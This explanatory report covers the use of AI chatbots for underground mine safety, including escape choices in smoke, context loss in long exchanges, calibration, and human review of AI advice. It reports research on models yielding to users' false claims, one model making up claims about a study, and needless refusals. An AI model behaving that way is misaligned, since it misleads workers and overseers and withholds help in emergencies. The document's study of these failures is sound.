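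The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook 2012* (2012) warns that its protective distance may need to be increased for daytime spills near sunset, over snow or under a strong inversion (warm air that traps cooler air below it), because the gas disperses more slowly. Liquid spills above 30°C may also need a longer distance. A model that took the sunset into account and advised the longer night-time distance could be right and still get a worse score. Ordinary software can copy 330 feet from a table, but a language model might help with this kind of judgement.

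### Smoke in an intake airway

An intake airway brings fresh air from the surface to the working area, and a return airway carries the used air out. Crews often plan to leave through the intake because it normally has the cleanest air. Smoke in the intake usually means the fire is between the crew and the surface, and the ventilation is blowing the smoke towards them.

Suppose seven miners see smoke coming up the intake. Fresh air is 1,800 metres away on foot. There is a store of one-hour self-rescuers 600 metres along the route, and a refuge 200 metres from the crew. The foreman asks a chatbot whether to get out or go to the refuge. (The case and its figures are invented.)

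The first part of the reply needs no more information: put on self-rescuers and goggles, get everyone together and alert the surface. The rest depends on facts that the foreman left out. If the crew can walk 30 metres a minute in smoke, or 15 with a stretcher, three possible situations look like this:

| Situation | To the store (600 m) | From the store to fresh air (1,200 m) | Likely best choice |
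| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-minute self-rescuers, everyone can walk | 20 minutes, so the oxygen runs out halfway | Not reached | Refuge, 7 minutes away |
| One-hour self-rescuers, everyone can walk | 20 minutes | 40 minutes on a new unit | Escape |
| One-hour self-rescuers, one miner on a stretcher | 40 minutes | 80 minutes, so the oxygen runs out | Leave the injured miner in the refuge while the others escape, unless there is a vehicle or another store |

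The foreman asks the same question in all three cases, so a chatbot that immediately answers yes or no will be wrong for some of these crews. The margins are also smaller than they look, because carrying a stretcher is hard work and makes people use oxygen faster.

Before choosing, a sound adviser would need to know:

- which self-rescuers the crew has, and how long ago they put them on
- how far away the next store and the refuge are
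- whether anyone is injured or missing
- where the fire is, and which routes have smoke
- what the gas detectors show
- whether the crew has a vehicle and a clear road
- whether the main fan is still running

General rules about routes are a poor substitute for these facts. Ryan and colleagues quote a crew that avoided the intake because the smoke was coming from there. The crew followed the conveyor until they hit heavy smoke, then crossed into the return and checked through doors for clear air. In another fire, a miner left a smoky return, found much clearer air in the intake and walked out. He hadn't told his crew, and three of them later went back into the smoke to look for him. A rule never to use the intake when there is smoke would have suited the first crew, but a rule always to use it would have suited this miner better.

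Seven questions at 30 seconds each would take three and a half minutes, more than a third of the time a ten-minute self-rescuer lasts. An underground coal fire can double in size every five to ten minutes, so after 20 minutes it could be 4 to 16 times as large. The adviser should therefore give the first action immediately, then ask about the self-rescuers, because that answer alone can reverse the choice. The control room may already know some of the other answers. If nobody replies, the crew is better off following the mine's emergency plan than a guess.

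The reply should also cover what to do if the plan fails, because the crew may not be able to ask again. For example, it should include which door leads to the other airway in case the crew meets heavy smoke.

### Practical limits

Most chatbots need an internet connection, which many underground workings don't have. Aquila has an underground wireless network that can carry emergency messages, but a fire or explosion can damage cables and cut the power. Ryan and colleagues recommend that crews practise escaping without contact with the surface. A small model stored on a handheld device would work without a connection, but small models did much worse than large ones at recognising hazards in images, and they may give worse advice in an emergency too.

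A miner wearing a self-rescuer can't dictate a question, because speech is difficult or impossible with the mouthpiece in and taking it out can be fatal. Crews signal with cap lamps or taps instead, such as one tap for yes and two for no. Typing in gloves and reading a screen through fogged goggles would be slow even for someone calm. At the changeover stations in the Aquila exercise, supervisors had trouble hearing a person on the phone, and a spoken reply from a chatbot would have been no clearer.

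The most likely user is therefore someone on the surface, such as a control room operator. That person has a better signal and less noise, but is already busy. At Aquila, the software for logging the incident was so slow that staff typed updates into a separate document and uploaded them afterwards. Having to enter information into another program could easily make things worse.

Long answers also take time to read. *ChEmREF* prints a reply of roughly 330 words from GPT-4o about a fire involving sodium superoxide. The evacuation distance comes after about 240 words, which take about a minute to read. The researchers criticise the reply for covering evacuation when the topic was fire. This seems a little unfair, because their sample prompt for fires asks for evacuation procedures. The real fault is that the distance did not come near the top. Asking the model to give the first action in one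 sentence might fix this, although a shorter reply is more likely to omit something.

A general chatbot also doesn't have the mine's plan. Mines mark their escape routes in different colours and move the stores of self-rescuers when the working area moves. A model with last month's map could send a crew to a store that is no longer there. Live data would help, but it can be wrong. During the Aquila exercise, the electronic tracking system and the tag board showed different numbers of people underground, and someone had to find out which was right.

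## Losing track of facts during a long exchange

In the Aquila exercise, the firefighting team took two hours to reach the simulated fire. A control room operator who used a chatbot for that long would send it dozens of updates, and a question near the end could depend on something reported at the start. Context loss occurs when the model stops acting on a fact or limit given earlier in the exchange.

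In tests from 2026, most current models followed one simple rule for a dozen turns (a turn is one message and its reply). They did worse over 50 turns, and worse still when they had several rules to follow. The best-supported remedy is to have ordinary software keep a table of current conditions outside the model and include it with every question, though a table that nobody updates can be worse than no table.

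### What the model has to work with

A chatbot's model doesn't retain the conversation between replies, so each time the user writes something, the software sends it the earlier messages again, along with any instructions, documents and sensor data. The most text a model can process at once is called its context window.

Typed messages fill this window slowly. Suppose it holds 128,000 tokens and each turn takes 600. Fifty turns then use only 30,000. But if the software also adds a 2,000-token table of sensor readings every minute, the readings alone fill the window in 64 minutes. (The figures are invented.)

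When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, describes a system that condenses the conversation in the background. This saves time and reduces computing costs, but an operator who can still scroll up to an early message may not realise that the model no longer receives it.

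### The north fan

Suppose a mine has two main fans, and each supplies one escape route with fresh air. During a night shift, the control room sends a chatbot these messages (the case is invented):

| Time | Message |
| --- | --- |
| 01:50 | Shift notes: both fans are running |
| 02:10 | The north fan is off for repairs |
| 02:15 to 03:15 | Thirty updates on gas readings, crew positions, a broken phone and a stalled loader |
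| 03:20 | There is a fire on the south conveyor. Which way should the crew go? |

The model recommends the north route because its fan will keep the air clear. With that fan off, the crew could walk into smoke. There are four likely explanations:

- The software cut the 02:10 message, or summarised it away.
- The message is still in the text, but the model doesn't use it and can't repeat it when asked.
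- The model can repeat that the fan is off, but recommends the route anyway.
- The model relies on the 01:50 shift notes, which are out of date.

To find out which it was, an investigator needs the exact text the software sent to the model at 03:20, so the software should save that text. If the 02:10 message is missing from it, the software cut the message, and a better model would not have helped.

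If the message is there, the investigator can copy the conversation up to 03:20 and, instead of requesting a route, ask the model which fans are running. Asking whether the north fan is off would reveal the answer. The question has to go in a copy because mentioning the fans in the live conversation could change the model's next recommendation.

| Answer in the copy | Likely failure |
| --- | --- |
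| Only the south fan is running | The model can repeat the fact but violates it |
| Both are running, according to the shift notes | An outdated fact governs the answer |
| The model doesn't know | The fact is present but the model doesn't use it |

The investigator can also put the 02:10 message and the route question alone into a new conversation. If the model still recommends the north route, it has failed to connect the fan with the route, and the length of the original conversation isn't the cause. Answers vary from run to run, so the investigator should repeat each test several times.

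### The 39% drop

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, with the information given either in one message or in pieces over several turns. In one problem about a boy making snowballs, separate messages gave the number he makes per hour, the number he wants and the rate at which they melt. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information came in pieces.

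Splitting up the tasks also changed their wording, but this explains little of the drop. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they scored 95% as high as they did on the original tasks.

Scores dropped even when a task was split across just two messages, so the 39% drop isn't really a measure of forgetting in long conversations. The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses and then stuck to their earlier answers. In the mine, a model that had recommended the north route at 02:00 might keep recommending it after the fan stopped. Results also varied widely, with about 50 points between the best and worst runs of the same task, so one successful trial is little evidence that a model will be reliable in a mine.

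The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and developers can train models to do better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that closed 75% to 100% of the gap on the maths task. The 39% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current models. But a high score on single questions is not enough to show that a model copes with conversations, because *TurnWise* (2026) found that handling conversations is a distinct ability.

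### Measurements from 2026

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. The rules came from real chats and covered style and format, such as using no pronouns or making every reply snarky. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. This is how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the last:

| Rules | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
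| --- | --- | --- |
| One from the start | 26% | 11% to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, with two more added later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% overstates the effect of a long conversation because it compares one rule at the start with three at the end. A model that follows each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, follows all three only about half the time. The 38% is a fairer measure because the number of rules stays the same.

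The software may also have caused some of the loss, because it dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. But this can't explain the last row, where accuracy fell by 27% even though the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven newer models one lasting rule or fact each and tested them after 3 to 12 turns. DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded every time, and five others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in 90% to 98% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in only 62%. The average over all seven barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

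In a smaller test of three models, scores fell as conversations grew longer. Between turn 12 and turn 50, DeepSeek-v4-Flash dropped from 100% to 95%, GPT-5.4 from 96% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 54% to 32.5%.

Zhu and Yuan also asked the models to repeat the rule in a copy of each failed conversation, and the models did so in 70 of 79 cases (89%). This figure is weak evidence of how often models break a rule they can still repeat, because a reply also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but answered the user's question badly. When the researchers scored rule-following and answer quality separately for 70 other replies, 30 failed overall but only 13 broke the rule.

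Models seem to follow numerical limits less reliably than they remember facts, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages, which put the gap at either 2 or 8 points. At turn 50, six models could always repeat their numerical rules but followed them in only 19 of 24 cases (79%). All five failures involved counting something in the reply itself, such as its words. Checking a gas reading against a limit doesn't require such counting. It is more like the price limit that GPT-5.4 broke when it recommended $349 headphones eight turns after a user had told it never to suggest anything above $50.

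*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) reports the steepest decline. Four open-weight models worked on logic, scheduling and seating puzzles in which each turn added one to three conditions. Even when software checked the answers and prompted the model to correct them, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. In one seating puzzle, Qwen3-8B had to put Karen in position 3, but by the fourth turn it had moved her to position 4.

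That is clearly context loss, but the puzzles also got harder with each turn, and had about 12 conditions by the end. Unlike Laban and colleagues, Kawada didn't test the models on the complete tasks in a single message, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to difficulty alone. The type of puzzle also mattered a lot. With the same checking, gpt-oss-120b solved 87% of scheduling turns and 36% of seating turns.

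### Do these results apply to a mine?

These are all general tests, and their percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for gas limits or closed roadways.

Safety facts about a mine could be easier or harder for a model to keep track of than style rules. A rule against pronouns conflicts with the model's normal way of writing in every sentence, while a fan's status matters only for a few answers. In Zhu and Yuan's test, models also kept plain facts better than most kinds of rules. But the user in a style test expects the rule to apply to every reply, whereas a supervisor who asks for a way out doesn't mention the fan, so the model has to infer that the route depends on it. Mine fans also normally run, so a model that loses track of a stopped fan may well answer as if it were running.

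Kawada's puzzles are closer to route planning, where several closures together can rule out a route that each one alone would leave open. But the puzzles are probably harder, because a seating plan has to satisfy every condition at once, while the choice between two escape routes may depend on only two or three facts.

The tests are therefore good evidence that models lose context, and they help in choosing remedies. Measuring the failure rate in a mine would require testing models on conversations from mines.

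No published test appears to have measured context loss in conversations about a mine or an industrial plant. The 2024 workshop on hazard analysis, where ChatGPT dropped the handbook's criteria a second time, gives only one example.

*Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) is the closest test in an emergency setting. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma-3-27B, guided simulated people past threats to an exit for up to 20 turns. More people ran into a threat when the threats moved, and fewer did when each person got individual messages. But the guiding model received an up-to-date map with every message it wrote, so it never had to rely on an old report of where the threats were. The same models also played the people, who could cause failures by ignoring good advice.

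### A table outside the model

The most direct remedy is to have ordinary software store the critical conditions and add them to every question. An entry might read "north fan: off, reported at 02:10 by the electrician". The fact then stays in the text, close to the question, however long the conversation gets.

Zhu and Yuan tested a version of this. Their software repeated the active rule at each turn, reworded it so a program could check it, and gave the model up to two more attempts if its reply broke the rule. At turn 12, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 54% to 78%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88% to 96% and GPT-5.4's from 96% to 99%. About three-fifths of the improvement seems to have come from repeating the rule.

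The danger is an outdated table. Zhu and Yuan also tested conversations in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule:

| What the model received | Replies that followed the old rule |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation alone | 1 of 35 |
| The conversation and an outdated table | 26 of 35 |
| The conversation and an updated table | 0 of 35 |

If the table still listed the north fan as running, the model would probably follow it even though the operator had reported the fan off. The fan's status should come directly from the control system where possible. For conditions that only people report, such as a blocked roadway, someone has to be responsible for updating the table, and each entry needs a timestamp so users can see how old it is.

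The table's contents also matter with small models. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations where users added and withdrew rules. Without a table, the model followed 13% of withdrawn rules. With a table of active rules, the figure was about the same, at 15%, but it rose to 38% when the table also listed the withdrawn rules, marked as not to be followed. The table should therefore show only what is true now, including entries such as "North fan: off", and past conditions should be kept in a separate log.

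This problem may largely disappear with better models. In *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B followed a withdrawn coding rule in 1% of cases when there were two rules and in 40% when there were eight. Two stronger models stayed near zero.

Asking the model itself to keep the table is much less promising, at least for small models. When Varshney and Yadav told Llama-3.1-8B to write out the current rules before each answer, its list was completely right only 0.3% of the time, and the share of active rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%.

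A correct table doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In Kawada's puzzles, giving the models a list of all the conditions so far changed accuracy by between −3 and +3 points. Checking each answer against the list and asking for corrections raised accuracy by 2 to 17 points. For the mine, software should therefore also check the recommended route against the table before anyone sees it.

*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes an assistant that leaves even less to the model. At the start of each session, its software tells the model either that the user's map shows a safe route or that there is none and the user should call 911. The model doesn't have to work out the route from old messages. In a mine fire, the software would have to update this information whenever conditions changed, because a route can close during a session.

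### Restating facts and starting afresh

An operator whose chatbot has no such table can repeat the critical facts with each question. This helps, but less than one might expect. Laban and colleagues tried it on four of their tasks with GPT-4o:

| How GPT-4o received the information | Score |
| --- | --- |
| In pieces over several turns | 59.1% |
| In pieces, with all earlier pieces repeated each turn | 65.3% |
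| In pieces, with everything repeated once at the end | 76.6% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% |

In the last two rows, the model had all the information in a single message before its final answer. The main difference is that the 76.6% conversation also contained the model's earlier attempts. Those attempts probably account for much of the gap, since models tend to hold on to their own wrong answers.

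This is a good reason to start a new session when the shift changes, or sooner if the model has made a mistake. But a new session loses anything that nobody carries over. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to collect everything the user has said and pasting the result into a new conversation. That is risky for safety facts, because a model that has lost track of the fan may also leave it out of the summary. The outgoing operator should write the handover from the control room's log, and the incoming operator should check it against the live readings.

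Removing unneeded material from a conversation may improve a model's answers only modestly. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, moved side discussions into separate branches in 30 software-engineering scenarios. This cut the average conversation from 31 messages to 13 but improved the quality of the answers by only 2.5%. Their scenarios tested distraction by irrelevant discussion, so the benefit could be larger when the earlier conversation contains a wrong answer about an escape route.

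### Reading back the conditions

People often repeat an important message back over the radio so that the sender can catch mistakes. An operator can do something similar by asking the chatbot to list the current conditions and comparing the list with the control room's records. There seem to be no published tests of this check with language models in safety work.

Models sometimes repeat a fact correctly and then ignore it, so a correct list can give false reassurance. A wrong or missing list doesn't prove that the model will ignore the facts, either. In one of Zhu and Yuan's smaller tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule in 6 of 10 cases but could repeat it in only 1.

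It is more useful to ask the model what the recommended route depends on. If the reply is "this route is safe only if the north fan is running", the operator can check the fan before sending anyone that way. The model may still leave out a condition, so the operator should also compare the route with the mine's list of closed roadways and stopped fans. That takes a few seconds if the list is on the same screen.

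## Confident wrong answers and whether people catch them

Nobody can check every reply from a chatbot, so it would help if models showed doubt when they were likely to be wrong. Current models still give many confident wrong answers, which are false or unsafe answers with no sign of doubt. In a test on financial documents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time.

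Having a person approve the advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed about 61% of the wrong advice they received and rejected 28% of the right advice.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident the answers are and how often they are right. Suppose a chatbot states its confidence in each of 300 answers about a mine's safety rules, and an expert then checks them all. (The figures are invented.)

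| Stated confidence | Answers | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 65 |

The chatbot is overconfident in the top row, where a reader who expects 10 wrong answers gets 30, and underconfident in the bottom row. The percentages also don't help much in deciding which answers to check, because the 90% answers are no more reliable than the 70% ones.

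To compare real models, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In the top row of the table, the chatbot stated 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, so it scored 0.70 × 0.1² + 0.30 × 0.9² = 0.25. If it had stated 70% for those answers, it would have scored 0.21, because the score improves when stated confidence matches accuracy.

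Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (higher is worse), about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. A score above 0.1875 is not necessarily bad, because a model that is right 70% of the time and accurately states 70% confidence also scores above it. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clearly poor, since stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones. The questions covered puzzles, arithmetic and obscure facts, so the scores are only a rough guide to how the models would do on safety questions.

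### Wording and stated percentages

A reader can judge a model's confidence from an answer's wording, from a percentage the model states, or from whether it gives the same answer when asked again, but these signals can conflict.

Wording affects readers more than it should. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely less on answers that express doubt in the first person, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that fluent explanations make advice more believable. But while helping Sánchez prepare the paper on financial documents, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three false claims about how the study worked, all in the same tone. When Sánchez challenged the claims, the model admitted making them up. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors happen, but an invented explanation in a gas report with correct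 readings would be just as hard to spot.

A model's stated confidence is sometimes informative, even though the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer. Sánchez asked six models 41 questions three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers and got 102 right. Fable 5's percentages were more useful. It was right 95% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, compared with 65% when it stated confidence in the 80s.

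The models did worse when Sánchez mixed in irrelevant documents, which made the test more like searching a mine's real files. Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in that test came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The grading program had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and a provisional correction lowered the figure to about 50%.

### Why a model can repeat the same error

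Asking a model the same question several times can catch only some kinds of error. If the model is guessing, its answers should differ.

Suppose a model answers 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and an operator asks each question three times. If the errors are random, all three answers are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time and all three are right 51% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the three answers always agree and are wrong 20% of the time, so asking again doesn't help the operator catch errors.

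The supervisor's gas question is probably of the second kind, because a model that compares each reading only with the alarm limit for that reading will give the same answer every time, that the crew can stay.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model's consistent answers are correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the 48% is weak evidence about how current models do on ordinary questions.

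Newer models reason at length before answering, which reduces their errors but makes the remaining ones more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. On 500 maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger one. Reasoning is still worth using because the models made far fewer errors with it.

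Asking a second model from another company helps somewhat because it is a partly independent check, but how independent is unclear. The six models in Sánchez's test came from six companies, yet they tended to fail on the same questions. On 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong, most of the models were wrong. That share falls to 14% after the provisional correction to the grading.

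Disagreement between repeated answers is more informative than agreement. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in sets of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

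Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴) if its errors are independent. The questions also started from ones that some model had already got wrong, so models should be more consistent on a typical set of easy questions. But the top five models solved every set at least once, so they sometimes failed at tasks they could do. Asking again would expose many such errors. An operator who gets two different answers should trust neither until someone has checked. Even two identical answers are only weak evidence that the model is right.

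Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that exam, which is another reason to be careful with models that watch cameras.

### Answering only when confident

With selective answering, the model abstains when its confidence is below a set threshold, and the question goes to a person. This lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, in return for fewer errors. Sánchez's results for Claude Fable 5, with only the relevant documents, show the trade:

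| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers wrong | Right answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 123 | 13 | 10.6% | 0 |
| Answer at 80% or above | 117 | 12 | 10.3% | 5 |
| Answer at 90% or above | 97 | 5 | 5.2% | 18 |

Withholding answers with a stated confidence below 80% has almost no effect. Raising the threshold to 90% halves the error rate, but it withholds 18 right answers to stop 8 wrong ones. Neither threshold removes any of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 errors, because the model stated at least 90% confidence every time.

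Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this formula, where t is the threshold, C the number of right answers, E the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions:

U = ((1 − t) × C − t × E) / N

With t = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, and a model that never answers scores zero. Fable 5 scores (0.1 × 110 − 0.9 × 13) / 123 = −0.006 if it answers everything and +0.038 if it answers only when it is at least 90% confident. GPT-5.6 Sol scores −0.071, which is worse than having no model. If a wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones, as it might when a crew's lives are at risk, Fable 5 scores below zero even with the 90% threshold. The counts are small and come from a finance test, so a mine would need to repeat the calculation with its own questions.

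A model's confidence can help people spot its wrong answers even if it isn't well calibrated, as long as wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of solving open maths problems and then tried 87 of them. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that moderate online content, found larger benefits for some models. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 13.6% of a random half of the items but on only 4.4% of the half it was most confident about. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but it was still wrong on 33% of its most confident half.

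When a chatbot withholds an answer, someone else has to provide it. On an ordinary day, a safety officer can look up the rule, but a crew in smoke may have nobody else to ask. A chatbot that can't tell which escape route is safe should therefore still tell the crew to put on their self-rescuers.

### A supervisor who insists that the area is clear

Suppose a supervisor reports 1.4% methane, and the chatbot advises withdrawing the crew. The supervisor replies that the sensor always reads high and the area is clear. That may be true, but it isn't a new measurement. A good adviser would ask for a reading from a second detector and stick to the withdrawal procedure in the meantime. Models often defer to the user instead, a tendency known as sycophancy.

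Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested this with a language model playing a user who held a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight, and who argued for up to 25 turns. A model failed if it stated the false claim as true. These are the failure rates on 100 false beliefs:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
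| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct fact even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 did the grading, and a person who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 86% of them. The simulated user never gave up and had 24 rhetorical tactics to choose from, so most real users would probably see lower rates. Few supervisors would argue for 25 turns, but one could plausibly argue for five.

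A mine could also be harder in one respect, because the models had learned how traffic lights work, while a chatbot can't see the mine roadway and may have only the supervisor's description of it.

Tang and colleagues analysed failures in which they could read the model's reasoning, and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them. Giving models more knowledge about gas would therefore not fix the problem by itself.

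A supervisor's rank may add to the pressure. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a test of five models that take images, appeals to authority worked better than social pressure in a single message, but social pressure worked better when the pressure continued. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) found that 42 small vision-language models dropped 20% of their right answers the first time the user asked them to reconsider, even without suggesting another answer. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to test an answer. It is better to ask the question again in a new conversation without stating a view.

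### Too much caution

A chatbot can also fail by not revising its answer when given new evidence. If the supervisor takes a second reading with a recently tested detector and gets 0.3%, the chatbot should take that into account.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested language models that had to decide whether to use specialist software's diagnoses of industrial faults. In a simulated chemical process, the models ignored correct diagnoses more often than they accepted wrong ones. When explicitly instructed on how to weigh the software's diagnoses, they accepted fewer wrong ones but also ignored more correct ones. Developers who train or instruct a model to resist pressure may well find that it also rejects more correct information.

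Unnecessary refusals are another form of excess caution. In *ConfidenceBench*, some models refused to recall single words from well-known books, mostly on copyright grounds. Such refusals do no harm in a quiz, but a miner who asks when to put on a self-rescuer and is told to consult a professional loses time and still doesn't know when to put it on. A chatbot that recommends evacuation for every gas reading has the same drawback as a monitor that constantly gives false alarms. There seem to be no published figures on how often current models refuse reasonable questions about industrial safety.

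### What people do with wrong advice

At 90% accuracy, one recommendation in ten is wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which one. The British Safety Council's article *Can AI be trusted with worker safety?* nevertheless suggests that users can trust any recommendation if accuracy is above 90%. Most companies would reply to concerns about wrong recommendations that a person reviews the advice first.

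*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested how well people do this. Participants received advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials, and could follow it or override it. This is what they did, as a share of all trials:

| The advice was | Followed | Overrode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right (75%) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Wrong (25%) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 63.9% of trials (54.2% and 9.7%, respectively). If they had followed the AI every time, the figure would have been 75%. They caught 39% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

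The participants followed most of the wrong advice, but this doesn't look like blind trust. They showed neither of two common signs of excessive reliance listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which are accepting advice more often than it is right and accepting wrong advice more often than right advice.

Among participants who also saw both explanations and separate advice for each type of data, appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong, but they followed the AI more often, which helps when it is usually right and would do harm if it were usually wrong.

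If the same rates applied to a model that gave 50 wrong answers in 1,000, reviewers would catch about 19 of the wrong answers, miss 31 and reject about 263 right ones. An experienced mine supervisor might do much better, but people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Siddique similarly argues that a safety team should list hazards before looking at the model's list. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it, so a link to the exact paragraph of a regulation is probably more useful than a page of reasoning. Users tend to dislike measures that make them stop and think, as *Is That Clear?* notes, so their ratings in a trial are a poor guide to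 which design is safer.

### A survey on gas alerts

The most relevant study from mining asked whether people trust a gas alert less when it comes from an AI system. Owusu-Tweneboah, Awuah-Offei and colleagues, in *Effect of System Type and Information on Miners' Decisions and Trust*, surveyed 200 people online in July 2024. Participants imagined working in an underground mine and were randomly assigned to one of four versions of the survey:

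| | Little information about the system | More information about the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-based monitoring | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| AI-based monitoring | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Everyone received two alerts. The first reported a gas leak below the threshold, and the second reported one above it and gave instructions. The researchers combined the answers to 12 questions into one score for trust and perceived safety.

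The scores participants gave did not differ detectably between human and AI systems (p = 0.957). More information raised the scores (p = 0.031) but explained only about 2% of the variation between people. Older participants gave higher scores.

None of the participants were miners, although the researchers matched them to US miners by age, gender and education. More importantly, nobody received a wrong alert, so the study can't show whether extra information helps people recognise one or just makes them trust every alert more. A high score is also hard to interpret because it combines trust with perceived safety, and someone who feels safe after reading that gas is above the threshold may be slower to leave.

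### Fitness for work

In *Application of large language models as decision support tools*, Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity Pro, a language-model system, with an experienced occupational physician at a company that builds and maintains electrical networks in Italy. The system and the physician separately judged whether 134 workers were fit for their jobs, and they agreed on every worker. They rated 96 fit, 27 fit with limitations and 11 fit with prescriptions, which here meant more frequent check-ups.

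Perfect agreement is striking, since calling everyone fit would have matched the physician in only 72% of cases. But the physician had been in charge of health checks at the company for over three years, and the paper doesn't mention removing earlier judgements from the records the system read. If they were still there, the system could have copied them. The study also gives no evidence on the most serious decision, declaring someone unfit for work, because nobody in it was unfit.

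The system did worse at proposing medical tests for each job. It left out alcohol tests for electricians and construction workers, and drug tests for heavy-vehicle drivers and warehouse workers. Those four jobs covered 104 of the 134 workers. It also omitted tetanus checks for several jobs. Vella and colleagues attribute the differences to how each side interpreted the regulations and working conditions. That may explain the omissions, but following the system's proposals would still leave some drivers without a drug test they should have had.

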